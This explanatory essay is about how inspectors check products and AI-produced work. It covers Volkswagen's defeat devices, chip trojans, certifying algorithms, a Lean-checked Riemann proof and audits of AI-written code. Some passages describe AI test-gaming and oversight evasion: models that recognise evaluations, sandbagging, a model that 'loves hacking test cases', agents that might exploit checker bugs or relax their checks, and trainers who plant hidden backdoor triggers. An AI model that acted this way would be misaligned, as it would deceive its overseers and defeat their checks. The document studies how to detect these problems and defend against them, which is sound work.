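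### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Random sampling wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, because software in the cars could detect a test. The company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during testing, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and damage health.

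In the standard test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored inputs such as speed and steering wheel position, which "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Regulators had published the test patterns, so Volkswagen's engineers knew which inputs would indicate a test.

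In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its managers had realised they couldn't make a diesel car that would both meet the new limits and sell well. Some engineers objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. The design process left plenty of evidence, including emails, but the regulators looked at test results and the company's own description of its cars.

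Neither EPA's own surveillance programme, which tested only a few dozen cars a year, nor manufacturers' testing of cars after sale revealed a problem (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). Even putting all 590,000 cars through the standard test would not have helped, because the software in each car would have detected the test.

#### Three cars and a portable instrument

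The discovery came from a small study. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had heard that some European diesels passed emissions tests but polluted heavily on the road, so it paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to test American versions, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on Californian motorways, through city centres and up a mountain. They also had standard laboratory test results for two of the cars.

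| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hills |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Cold starts normally raise emissions, but they can't explain this difference, because the laboratory test included one and the road tests began with the engine warm.

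Car C, a BMW, was a useful comparison because if all three cars had done badly everywhere, Volkswagen could have argued that ordinary driving was too demanding for a diesel engine.

The road measurements showed that something was wrong but not why. Volkswagen at first called it a software problem that a recall would fix, and EPA didn't formally accuse the company until September 2015, 16 months after the report. Other makers' diesels also exceeded the limits on the road, but at that point only Volkswagen had been accused of using software to cheat the test. Some manufacturers were legally exploiting gaps in the test, which let them "observe the letter of a regulation while disregarding its spirit and intent" (ICCT, 2015).

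An inspector can't tell from the size of a gap like this whether the maker optimised for the test or cheated. Finding out usually requires looking at how the maker designed the product. But the gap is reason enough for a buyer who only wants clean air to reject the car.

#### What regulators changed

A US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) already let EPA look for this kind of software by testing any car under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA told manufacturers in a letter to expect such tests in addition to the standard ones, but didn't say which driving patterns it would use (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*).

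EPA's change follows the logic of the inspection game, because manufacturers know that extra tests will happen but can't prepare for a particular one. A test that could be almost any ordinary drive is also harder for software to detect.

A European Commission working group was already preparing to add road testing to the EU's approval process in 2014, before the dieselgate scandal (ICCT, 2014). The EU then also introduced new test cycles, compulsory checks on cars already in use, enforcement powers for the Commission and a role for independent testers, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). The auditors warned that manufacturers might find ways around the new tests too, and that the cost could limit independent testing (*EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain*).

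The latest EU emissions law, Euro 7, began to apply on 29 November 2026, according to EU Monitor (2024). A 2026 table of approval requirements from the Council of the EU lists the absence of manipulation devices separately from the emissions results. The text of the law on EUR-Lex also requires national authorities to treat well-supported complaints from outsiders as a risk factor when they decide what to check. That seems sensible, since outsiders found the Volkswagen problem.

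### Comparing the object with a trusted reference

Road testing worked because the researchers knew what clean exhaust should look like. Finding a deliberate change inside an object is harder because the inspector may not know what to look for. A trustworthy description of what should be there makes the search much easier.

A company that designs a computer chip, for example, often pays a factory elsewhere to make it, and may worry that somebody altered the chip along the way. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested whether inspectors could detect such changes. One team prepared four chips that differed in places from their design files. Another team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with the files. The chips covered four generations of manufacturing, from 90 nanometres down to 28, according to the summary posted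 by IACR (2022), a cryptology association.

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 modifications, and the three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. This is impressive for deliberate changes, but it shows a detection rate of only about 82 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the aerospace standard requires 90 percent. Preparing a chip for the microscope also normally destroys it, so a buyer would have to test a random sample and trust that the remaining chips are the same.

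Puschner and colleagues assume that the original design is harmless. If somebody had tampered with the design file, the chip would match it and the inspectors would find nothing. Defending the design has proved difficult. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with a total of 23 chip designers tried to remove every weakness from a set of layouts before manufacture, but even their best layouts still had some weaknesses.

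For 3D-printed metal parts, an inspector can similarly compare an X-ray scan with the design file. The file specifies the part's shape but little about its strength, so the inspector also needs a reference for the material, such as results from a trial part that a laboratory has cut up. Both references must come from a source the suspected person couldn't change. If the same compromised computer holds the design file and runs the printer, even a perfect match between the scan and the file proves very little.

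AI models have no equivalent of the chip's design file. A model consists of billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can write down in advance what they should be, so an inspector who suspects tampering has nothing to compare them with.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Someone who trains an AI model for a customer could build in a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes the model's answer when the input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company for a program to approve or reject loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

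They proved two main results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The first applies to any classifier when an inspector can only give it inputs and see its answers. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored version, and no efficient method will find even one input where it differs from the original. "Efficient" here means the work doesn't grow impossibly fast as the problem gets larger.

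The second result applies to models trained with a method called random Fourier features. If the trainer controls the random numbers used in training, and certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even when the inspector can see everything, including the model's internal numbers and the training data. A similar result covers a simple kind of neural network.

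If their assumptions hold, these results show that no general test can clear every model from a trainer you don't trust. They don't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor, and the second result doesn't cover today's large language models.

Random testing fails here for a different reason than it did with Volkswagen. If only one in a trillion ordinary loan applications contains the signal by accident, the bank can test a million of them and have about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it. An attacker can send the signal every time. Bad welds are already in the building when the inspector draws a sample, but an attacker using a backdoor chooses the harmful input after the inspection is over.

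Evidence about how a model was trained could help. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or the trainer could prove it followed an agreed procedure with properly random ones. This would add a lot of computation and would work only if both sides agreed on the training method in advance, which is much harder when the customer is paying for the trainer's expertise in choosing one.

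Backdoors that come only from bad training data are easier to defend against. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on some of the examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model the secret signal, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way. But the defender needs examples of the signal, and may not have any before an attack. The 2022 result still applies to a trainer who controls the random numbers.

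### Removing a fault without finding it

You can sometimes remove a fault without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares a way of removing some backdoors to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

Suppose a program does simple arithmetic, keeps only the last two digits of each answer, and gets a random 15 percent of questions wrong, possibly including 40 + 7. To find 40 + 7, you pick a random number, such as 25, and ask for 40 + 25, which is 65, and 7 − 25, which is −18, or 82 because the program adds 100 to negative answers. Then you ask for 65 + 82, which gives 47. All three answers will be right about 61 percent of the time. If you repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, it will almost certainly be right, even if the program always gets 40 + 7 wrong when asked directly.

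The method works because addition has a known structure that lets you replace one question with several random ones. For AI models, Goldwasser and colleagues need the true answers to follow certain simple patterns, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. They don't assume the model is honest, but the correct answers must come from nature and not from the attacker. They call their results preliminary evidence that this could work on real models. It isn't clear that a question like "is this building design safe?" has a structure simple enough to use.

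The strengthening work at Hung Hom relied on the same idea, since the extra steel would help no matter where the bad couplers were. Buildings can often be strengthened, so a physical inspector may find this problem easier to handle than someone checking software would.

### AI models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise a test, but a language model can sometimes guess from a task's wording that it is being tested, and its output sometimes mentions that suspicion.

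A model that says it suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of that suspicion. Volkswagen's software was useful to the company because it could tell a test from an ordinary drive. If a model is just as suspicious during ordinary work, its suspicion can't help it behave well only in tests. Evaluators would need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use, and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

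Auditors could make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, or check the model's behaviour while people are using it. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists auditing before release as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring in use and investigating incidents. If models can recognise audits, oversight has to rely more on monitoring and investigation, just as it took road measurements to expose diesel cars that recognised emissions tests.

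### Are makers really this devious?

A builder could object that this is paranoid, and there is good evidence that most makers are trying to do a decent job. The glued joints in the FAA-sponsored review mostly failed for ordinary reasons such as dirty surfaces, and nobody seems to have left the bolts out of Boeing's door plug on purpose. Inspectors who treated every contractor as a saboteur would waste a lot of money.

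But how often makers cheat depends on the industry and what people can gain. Yacobucci lists cases since 1973 in which EPA accused manufacturers of using defeat devices, including Chrysler, General Motors and, in 1998, seven makers of heavy engines. Volkswagen was among those accused in 1973. When many products run the same software, one dishonest decision can affect all of them, so a low rate of dishonest decisions doesn't guarantee a low rate of bad products.

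The evidence on whether machines deliberately deceive is mixed. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that in December 2025 UK AISI had no evidence of models underperforming on purpose without being prompted to. UK AISI has since detected attempts to cheat in evaluations. Optimisation is the more ordinary worry, since it doesn't require any intent from the machine. If a company keeps adjusting a welding robot until more of its welds pass ultrasound, the welds will also be tougher only if the same changes happen to improve toughness. Programs that an AI writes to pass a set of tests can have the same problem.

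The cheapest precautions don't require the inspector to decide who is honest. Testing 52 welds chosen at random after the robot has finished costs about the same as testing the 52 easiest to reach, and it also gives better evidence about accidental faults. Electron microscopes and secret road tests cost much more, so it makes sense to keep them for products where somebody has a lot to gain from cheating or a single hidden fault could kill people.

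## Checking AI-written code, proofs and designs

An inspector can read every line of a program, which isn't possible with the inside of a weld. Programs are also easy to copy exactly, so the inspector can run a copy on a million inputs, or try to crash it, and then certify the original. Comparing hashes takes seconds and confirms that the two are identical, whereas a laboratory that breaks a test weld has to argue that the production weld is similar.

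These advantages make it tempting to let AI systems write code, proofs and designs unwatched and check only the results. People who favour this often appeal to the broader principle that checking work is easier than doing it.

### Is checking easier than making?

AI researcher Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, argued for this principle in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* in 2022. Leike wanted AI systems to take over much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI do what people intend, while humans evaluated the results. That plan works only if checking is easier than making, both in most fields and for the particular work people hand over, and if the checks catch the errors that matter.

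Many everyday cases support the general claim that work is easier to check than to produce. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a mathematical example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

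Leike also points out that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, which would mean that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. This is weaker support than it sounds, because NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the belief doesn't tell us whether a task like writing secure software is in that class.

Leike's example for messier work is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes over 1,000 hours, while the reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77 percent of the accept-or-reject decisions. The conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree 62.5 percent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The reviewers' agreement was therefore better than chance, but not hugely so, though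 Leike calls it incredibly high. Two committees can also agree about a paper and both miss the same mistake.

Leike acknowledges exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in them without laboratory equipment, so low-quality products flood the market. Deliberately misleading work may be much harder to check than honest work. And if you suspect that a program is malicious, so you don't dare run it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

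In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks hidden flaws are the norm. Wentworth argues that if you researched any household item in depth, such as a keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, you would usually find a flaw that makes your life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so companies have no reason to fix them. Wentworth expects people who outsource work to AI to have the same trouble, because they won't know what to look for.

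In one of Wentworth's examples, which is close to ordinary software inspection, a contractor delivers a lot of C code and the customer wants to know whether it does the job and has no security holes. Tools exist that can prove such things, but stating the requirements precisely can take as much work as writing the code.

One commenter on the post replied that looking into popular products mostly turned up good points they hadn't known about. The refrigerator example is also consistent with Leike's principle, because a buyer who can't spot every flaw in a refrigerator would still do far worse trying to build one. But that principle isn't enough for an inspector, who has to know that the refrigerators they certify won't catch fire, even if checking one is easier than building it.

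Inspectors do have an advantage over shoppers because they can refuse. Another commenter noted that a good reviewer who can't follow a piece of code asks for an explanation or a simpler version. This helps when the code is confusing, but not when it looks correct and has errors the reviewer doesn't notice.

Neither side has changed its mind much since. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike was more optimistic than ever about alignment, but wrote that Anthropic hadn't made much progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", where it is unclear what counts as a good answer. Leike also warned that current methods only work if people can read and understand what the models produce. According to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Wentworth argued in 2025 that the most likely route to disaster is AI slop (plausible but poor work) rather than deliberate scheming.

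They disagree mainly about how much important work is fuzzy. It makes more sense for a certifier to ask about each kind of work separately, because the answer differs greatly for a proof, a program and a bracket.

### Answers that come with a certificate

The strongest form of finished-product inspection is the checkable certificate, evidence delivered with a result that lets anyone verify it without trusting its maker.

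Suppose a program you know nothing about tells you that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both, is 18. It's easy to confirm that 18 divides both, since 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18. But a larger number might divide them too. So the program also gives you this equation:

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left-hand side, so it must also divide 18. No number larger than 18 can do that, so 252 and 198 have no common divisor larger than 18. You can confirm this without trying other divisors or learning how the program found its answer.

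The checks would have caught a wrong answer, whether the program was faulty or designed to deceive. An answer of 36 would have failed the division. An answer of 6 couldn't have come with a matching equation, because sums and differences of multiples of 252 and 198 are always multiples of 18.

Computer scientists call a program that works this way a *certifying algorithm*. Suppose a manager wants to split 500 workers into two shifts so that no two people who dislike each other work together. If a split exists, the program can list who works each shift. If none exists, the program can list, for example, a ring of five workers, each of whom dislikes the next. Neighbors in the ring would have to work different shifts, which is impossible with an odd number of people. The manager can check either answer in minutes.

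*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) explains why checking certificates suits AI. A language model can search for the answer by any method, and a small trusted program checks the certificate. The model's mistakes can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass.

*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, applies the idea to programs. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys certain safety rules, and the customer's computer checks the proof before running the program. Suppose the program stores ten readings and uses a number to pick one. If that number were ever 11, the program might read somebody else's data, so the proof has to show that the number always stays between 1 and 10. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which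 case the program still obeys the safety rules.

A proof about a program covers only the rules the customer wrote down. For example, a program proven to access only its own memory can still calculate the wrong tax.

Many useful claims have no short certificate. A delivery route is enough to show that its own length is under 500 miles, but showing that no shorter route exists may take an enormous proof, and nobody knows a method that always gives a short one. Physical objects are even harder to certify, since no equation can show that the layers of a particular wall have bonded.

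### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. One of the most popular is Lean, which has a large library of mathematics called Mathlib.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no paper, only a four-page announcement and the Lean source code. The code ran to about 17 million lines.

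Mathematicians would normally check a proof by reading it, which can take years if the proof is hard. Here, checking took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (21 November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct after checking four things.

The communities first confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is only a couple of lines long and was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. The hypothesis is that every input where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. The formal statement also excludes the input 1, where the function has no proper value. The communities then confirmed that the code compiles, and used two independent tools to check that it proves exactly the theorem in Mathlib. Finally, several separately written programs checked the proof.

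*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took about 28 minutes, and another took just over three minutes. A third hit its default step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

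Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the same company whose AI had found the proof. That would be a serious conflict of interest in most kinds of inspection, but it matters much less here because Sutherland posted the files, their hashes and the commands, so anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest check. Rubinstein's separate check at the University of Waterloo also found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

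The check doesn't depend on how Claude found the proof. Claude may have made many wrong turns, but nobody needs a log of them. Nor does anyone need an equivalent of the mill report or the furnace record, because the inspectors checked every step of the proof itself and not a sample of similar proofs.

They didn't even need to understand it. Rubinstein's explanation for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove outright. The Lean proof is nonetheless complete, and Alpöge posted a much shorter version of it, about 76,000 lines long, on 25 November.

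#### Trusting the checker

The inspectors still have to trust the checking programs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in bugs found that year in Lean's *kernel*, the small core that checks proofs, and in other checkers. The spike came because AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner hadn't seen an agent do this without being asked.

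One defence is to use several checkers written by different people, since a false proof would then need to exploit a bug in each of them. Breitner also created con-leche, the checker that took three minutes. It comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it never accepts a false statement. Something has to check that proof too, so people will always have to trust a few programs, but anyone can examine them.

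Compiling a stranger's Lean code also runs it, so malicious code could damage the inspector's computer or interfere with the check. The communities therefore ran the independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof that contains only data.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because experts had agreed on the formal statement long before anyone had a proof. Usually whoever writes the proof also writes the formal statement, so the two lines stating the result deserve more attention than the millions of lines in the proof.

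Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, shows how easily a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles. But Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. That mistake would come to light quickly because nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that is true and easier to prove than the real theorem is more dangerous.

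OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of them came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these, or 13 percent, doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily have thought that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

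Reading a theorem's statement can also be a big job. In one recent formal proof concerning the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Eigner and colleagues describe the general problem with three terms. The *claim* is what the author means, the *artefact* is what the computer checks, and the *verdict* is the result. A good tool makes the verdict reliable for the artefact, but it can't check whether the artefact matches the claim.

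| Work | Claim | Artefact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The result holds for all odd numbers | A formal statement about prime numbers | Proof accepted |
| Program | It sorts a list of names | A test that the output is in alphabetical order | Test passed |
| Bracket | It will hold the pump in service | A computer model with a steady load | Stress below the limit |

A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list would pass the check in the second row, because an empty list counts as sorted. Someone has to remember to also require that the output contain all the original names.

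The gap between claim and artefact is the same as the gap between safety and conformity. A formal statement is a specification. A proof shows conformity to it more convincingly than any X-ray, but the specification can still be wrong.

Eigner and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation into formal language is faithful. A second AI isn't a reliable safeguard either, since two systems that misread a sentence in the same way will agree. Only a paper's author can answer some questions, such as whether "the largest value is 0.37" gives an exact value or a rounded one.

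One useful check is to translate the formal statement back into plain language and compare it with the original. Another is to change one condition at a time and recheck the proof. If a supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem still passes when you allow *n* to be 2, something is wrong, because 3² + 4² = 5².

### Code that passes its tests

Very little software comes with a proof. Most programmers rely instead on tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *LLM verification* (2025) lists "whether code passes a specific test" as something that takes little effort to check, and whether it fulfils a specification as something that takes a lot.

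Some software takes far longer to write than to check, at least for the features a user can see. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though checking that it works is quick. A visitor can tell that photos load, but can't tell from using the site whether a stranger can download their private messages.

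In 2025 METR, an AI evaluation group, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects to compare passing tests with satisfying the people who maintain the code. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the patches METR reviewed by hand was ready to use as is. Typical problems were missing tests and documentation, and poor code quality.

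METR followed this with a larger study in 2026, in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for a standard set of programming tasks. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests. The maintainers also turned down some human-written patches that their projects had accepted, and METR adjusted its estimate to account for this.

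I would be careful with the "half" figure. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which are well behind current ones, and the models couldn't respond to feedback as a human contributor would. A patch rejected for being hard to read also isn't necessarily dangerous. But some rejected patches broke other code or didn't properly fix the problem, and the tests had missed this.

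More thorough tests help. Eigner and colleagues mention a well-known benchmark on which a substantial share of the solutions counted as correct failed once researchers extended the tests. Keeping some tests secret also helps, for the same reason that an inspector should wait until the robot has finished before choosing which welds to test. Leike recalls that one of Anthropic's 2025 models "loves hacking test cases", meaning it would find ways to pass a test without solving the problem. No practical amount of testing is enough when failures must be extremely rare.

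AI can also help with inspection. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that finding a subtle bug in a large program is hard, but judging whether a possible bug is real is much easier once a model has pointed it out. In earlier work at OpenAI, people found 50 percent more flaws with a model's help than without it.

This works well for the bugs the model reports. When it reports none, the inspector has nothing to confirm and must rely on the model's detection rate, as when an ultrasonic test finds no flaws in a weld. Someone could measure that rate by planting bugs, but bugs planted by a programmer may be easier to find than ones an AI writes by accident.

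### When a tool needs its own approval

Aviation had a rule for machine-written code long before language models. DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for software in airliners, sets out the reviews and tests that flight software must go through. A company that uses a tool to skip or automate any of these without otherwise verifying the tool's output must qualify the tool. A companion document, DO-330, explains how.

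DO-178C doesn't require a person to write the code, so a company could already let an AI model write flight software without qualifying the model, provided that it verified the code as thoroughly as if an employee had written it.

| How the company uses AI on the most critical software | What it must qualify |
|---|---|
| The AI writes code, and the company does all the usual reviews and tests | Nothing |
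| The AI writes code, and the company skips some checks because it trusts the AI | The AI, at the strictest of five levels |
| The AI reviews code in place of a person | The AI, at the least strict level |
| The AI reviews code, and the company also drops other checks because of its verdict | The AI, at the second least strict level |

A tool that writes aircraft code has to meet stricter requirements than a tool that reviews it, because a writing tool can introduce errors, while a reviewing tool can only miss existing ones.

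Ordinary software can meet the strictest level, though doing so is demanding. SCADE, a commercial tool that turns engineers' control diagrams into C code, has a code generator qualified to that level. Its developers wrote requirements for the generator and tested it against them, much as they would for flight software. It's hard to see how anyone could do this for a large language model in 2026, because nobody can trace any of its billions of parameters to a requirement.

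A company that wants AI-written flight code realistically has to verify all of it, and verification is often the expensive part. It could save some work by having the AI draw SCADE diagrams, which people would review before SCADE's qualified code generator turned them into code. It could also have the AI write formal proofs, which a supplement to DO-178C accepts in place of some tests. Qualifying a small proof checker is much more feasible than qualifying the model that wrote the proofs.

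Verifying AI-written work "as if an employee had written it" provides less assurance if AI does everything. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires many of the checks to be done independently of the author. If one model writes the detailed requirements, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all three, and every test will pass. A second copy of the same model would be a poor independent reviewer.

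### Rebuilding from source

Reading source code is useful only if the program people run came from that code. A *compiler* translates source code into the machine instructions a computer runs, and somebody could tamper with the program at that stage.

In an attack discovered in 2020, hackers slipped malicious code into a product made by SolarWinds, an American software company, while the company's systems were compiling it. The stored source code was clean, so a reviewer could have read every line without finding anything. The company then signed the infected program and sent it to thousands of customers.

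The remedy is *reproducible builds*, in which the same source, compiled with the same tools, always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can then compile the source independently and compare hashes, and a mismatch means something went wrong. This check doesn't require a record of what happened on the developer's machines, but it won't catch a compromised compiler that everyone uses.

Developers can't normally reproduce a trained model bit for bit, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. A hash can therefore show that your copy matches the published model, but it "reveals nothing" about whether the model came from the training procedure its developer describes.

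Training the same AI model twice can give different results, partly because computers round numbers. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thousands of processors working in parallel may add their results in a slightly different order each time, and the tiny differences grow as training goes on. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but an independent auditor would still have to repeat the whole training run, which is enormously expensive for a leading model.

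An auditor could instead ask for saved copies of the model from different stages of training, pick a short stretch of training at random and repeat only that. The results would be close but not identical, so the auditor would have to decide how much difference to allow. A dishonest developer might hide a change within that allowance.

Even if a rebuilt model exactly matched the original, that would only show that the developer followed the stated procedure. A reader can't work out what a model should do from its training data and code, as they can from an ordinary program's source. A rebuilt model therefore can't serve as a trusted reference the way a chip's design file can.

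Users of a model that runs on its developer's computers often can't check whether it's the same model as last month. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months. Customers couldn't go back to the earlier version, so anyone who had approved the model for a particular job in the first month had approved a version that was no longer available.

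### Designs for physical parts

Suppose an AI system designs the aluminium bracket from the earlier example with thin, branching arms and half the usual weight. No engineer would have drawn it, and the system can't reliably explain why it produced that shape.

Most of the approval process for an AI-designed aircraft bracket depends little on how the AI arrived at the design. Engineers can calculate the stresses in the bracket with the same software they use for any other, and they can make ten of them and load them until they break. The aviation rules on type certificates require evidence about the design, not the designer's reasoning, so human engineers have always been able to get a sound design approved even if their reasons for choosing it were poor.

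A design can meet its specification and still fail on requirements that nobody wrote down. The specification may require a bracket to carry 5,000 newtons and weigh under 300 grams, but omit that a mechanic has to reach the bolts with a wrench, that water mustn't collect in the corners, or that the bracket mustn't resonate with the pump. Human designers meet many such requirements without thinking about them, because they start from older brackets that already do. A system that searches for the lightest shape may remove any feature whose purpose isn't in the specification.

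An unusual shape can also fail in a way that the usual checks don't cover. Suppose the software thins a round arm to 80 percent of its original diameter. The arm's cross-sectional area, and so its strength when pulled, falls to 64 percent. But a slender arm pushed from both ends can suddenly bow sideways, or buckle. Resistance to buckling depends on the fourth power of the diameter, so it falls to 41 percent. Traditional brackets may be too stout to buckle, and an engineer using a checklist for them might check only the stress.

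Any competent engineer would add buckling to the list of possible failures, because the bracket's arms are so thin. It is harder to anticipate a failure that no bracket has ever had. Engineers could compensate with extra strength, wider testing and a cautious introduction into service, though the extra strength would add back some of the weight the AI saved.

The same problem with unstated requirements occurs in software design, where it has been tested. In *ForgeSystem*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design and write specialised software for training and running AI models. The agents' training programs used the hardware 1.05 to 1.33 times as efficiently as standard ones. Their *kernels* (small programs for a single type of calculation) matched or beat expert-written ones in 18 of 22 set-ups.

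Speed is easy to measure, but a training program can run faster by doing its arithmetic less precisely, which may produce a worse model. In controlled comparisons, He and colleagues found that stating the quality requirements explicitly steered the agents towards changes that preserved quality. The researchers also forbid the agents that write the software from relaxing the checks or altering the reference results, which is sensible whenever a system keeps revising its work until it passes.

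He and colleagues expect that people may come to trust the system that produces such software, and not just each program, much as building officials trust an approved fabricator. The comparison is imperfect because an approved fabricator mostly makes the same kinds of truss repeatedly, while this system makes something different for each customer. A hundred good programs are therefore weaker evidence about the next program than a hundred good trusses would be about the next truss.

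## Checking AI-produced research

In November 2023, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. The team had given it 58 targets that calculations predicted would be stable. Software chose the ingredients and the furnace temperature, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and put the products in an X-ray machine. The A-Lab also inspected its own work, using software to decide whether the target had formed and to propose another recipe if there was too little of it.

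The inspection relied on diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the arrangement of its atoms. The software calculated the pattern of peaks that the target should produce and compared it with the measured one. A close match is good evidence that the sample is the target, but similar crystals can have very similar patterns.

In 2024, a group of chemists including Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London reanalysed the A-Lab's data and concluded that the lab hadn't discovered any new materials. Some of the matches were poor, but the most common problem was disorder. A predicted compound might contain two metals, each with its own set of positions in the crystal. In a furnace, the metals often share those positions at random, which makes a different material that chemists may have known for decades. The critics thought about two-thirds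 of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

Ceder accepted that a person could have analysed the diffraction data better, but defended the main claim that an autonomous laboratory could plan and carry out the syntheses.

An inspector can check whether a sample is the claimed compound by measuring the powder more carefully, because an ordered crystal usually produces extra weak peaks that a disordered one lacks. Whether the compound is new is a separate question that no measurement can answer, so the inspector has to search the literature.

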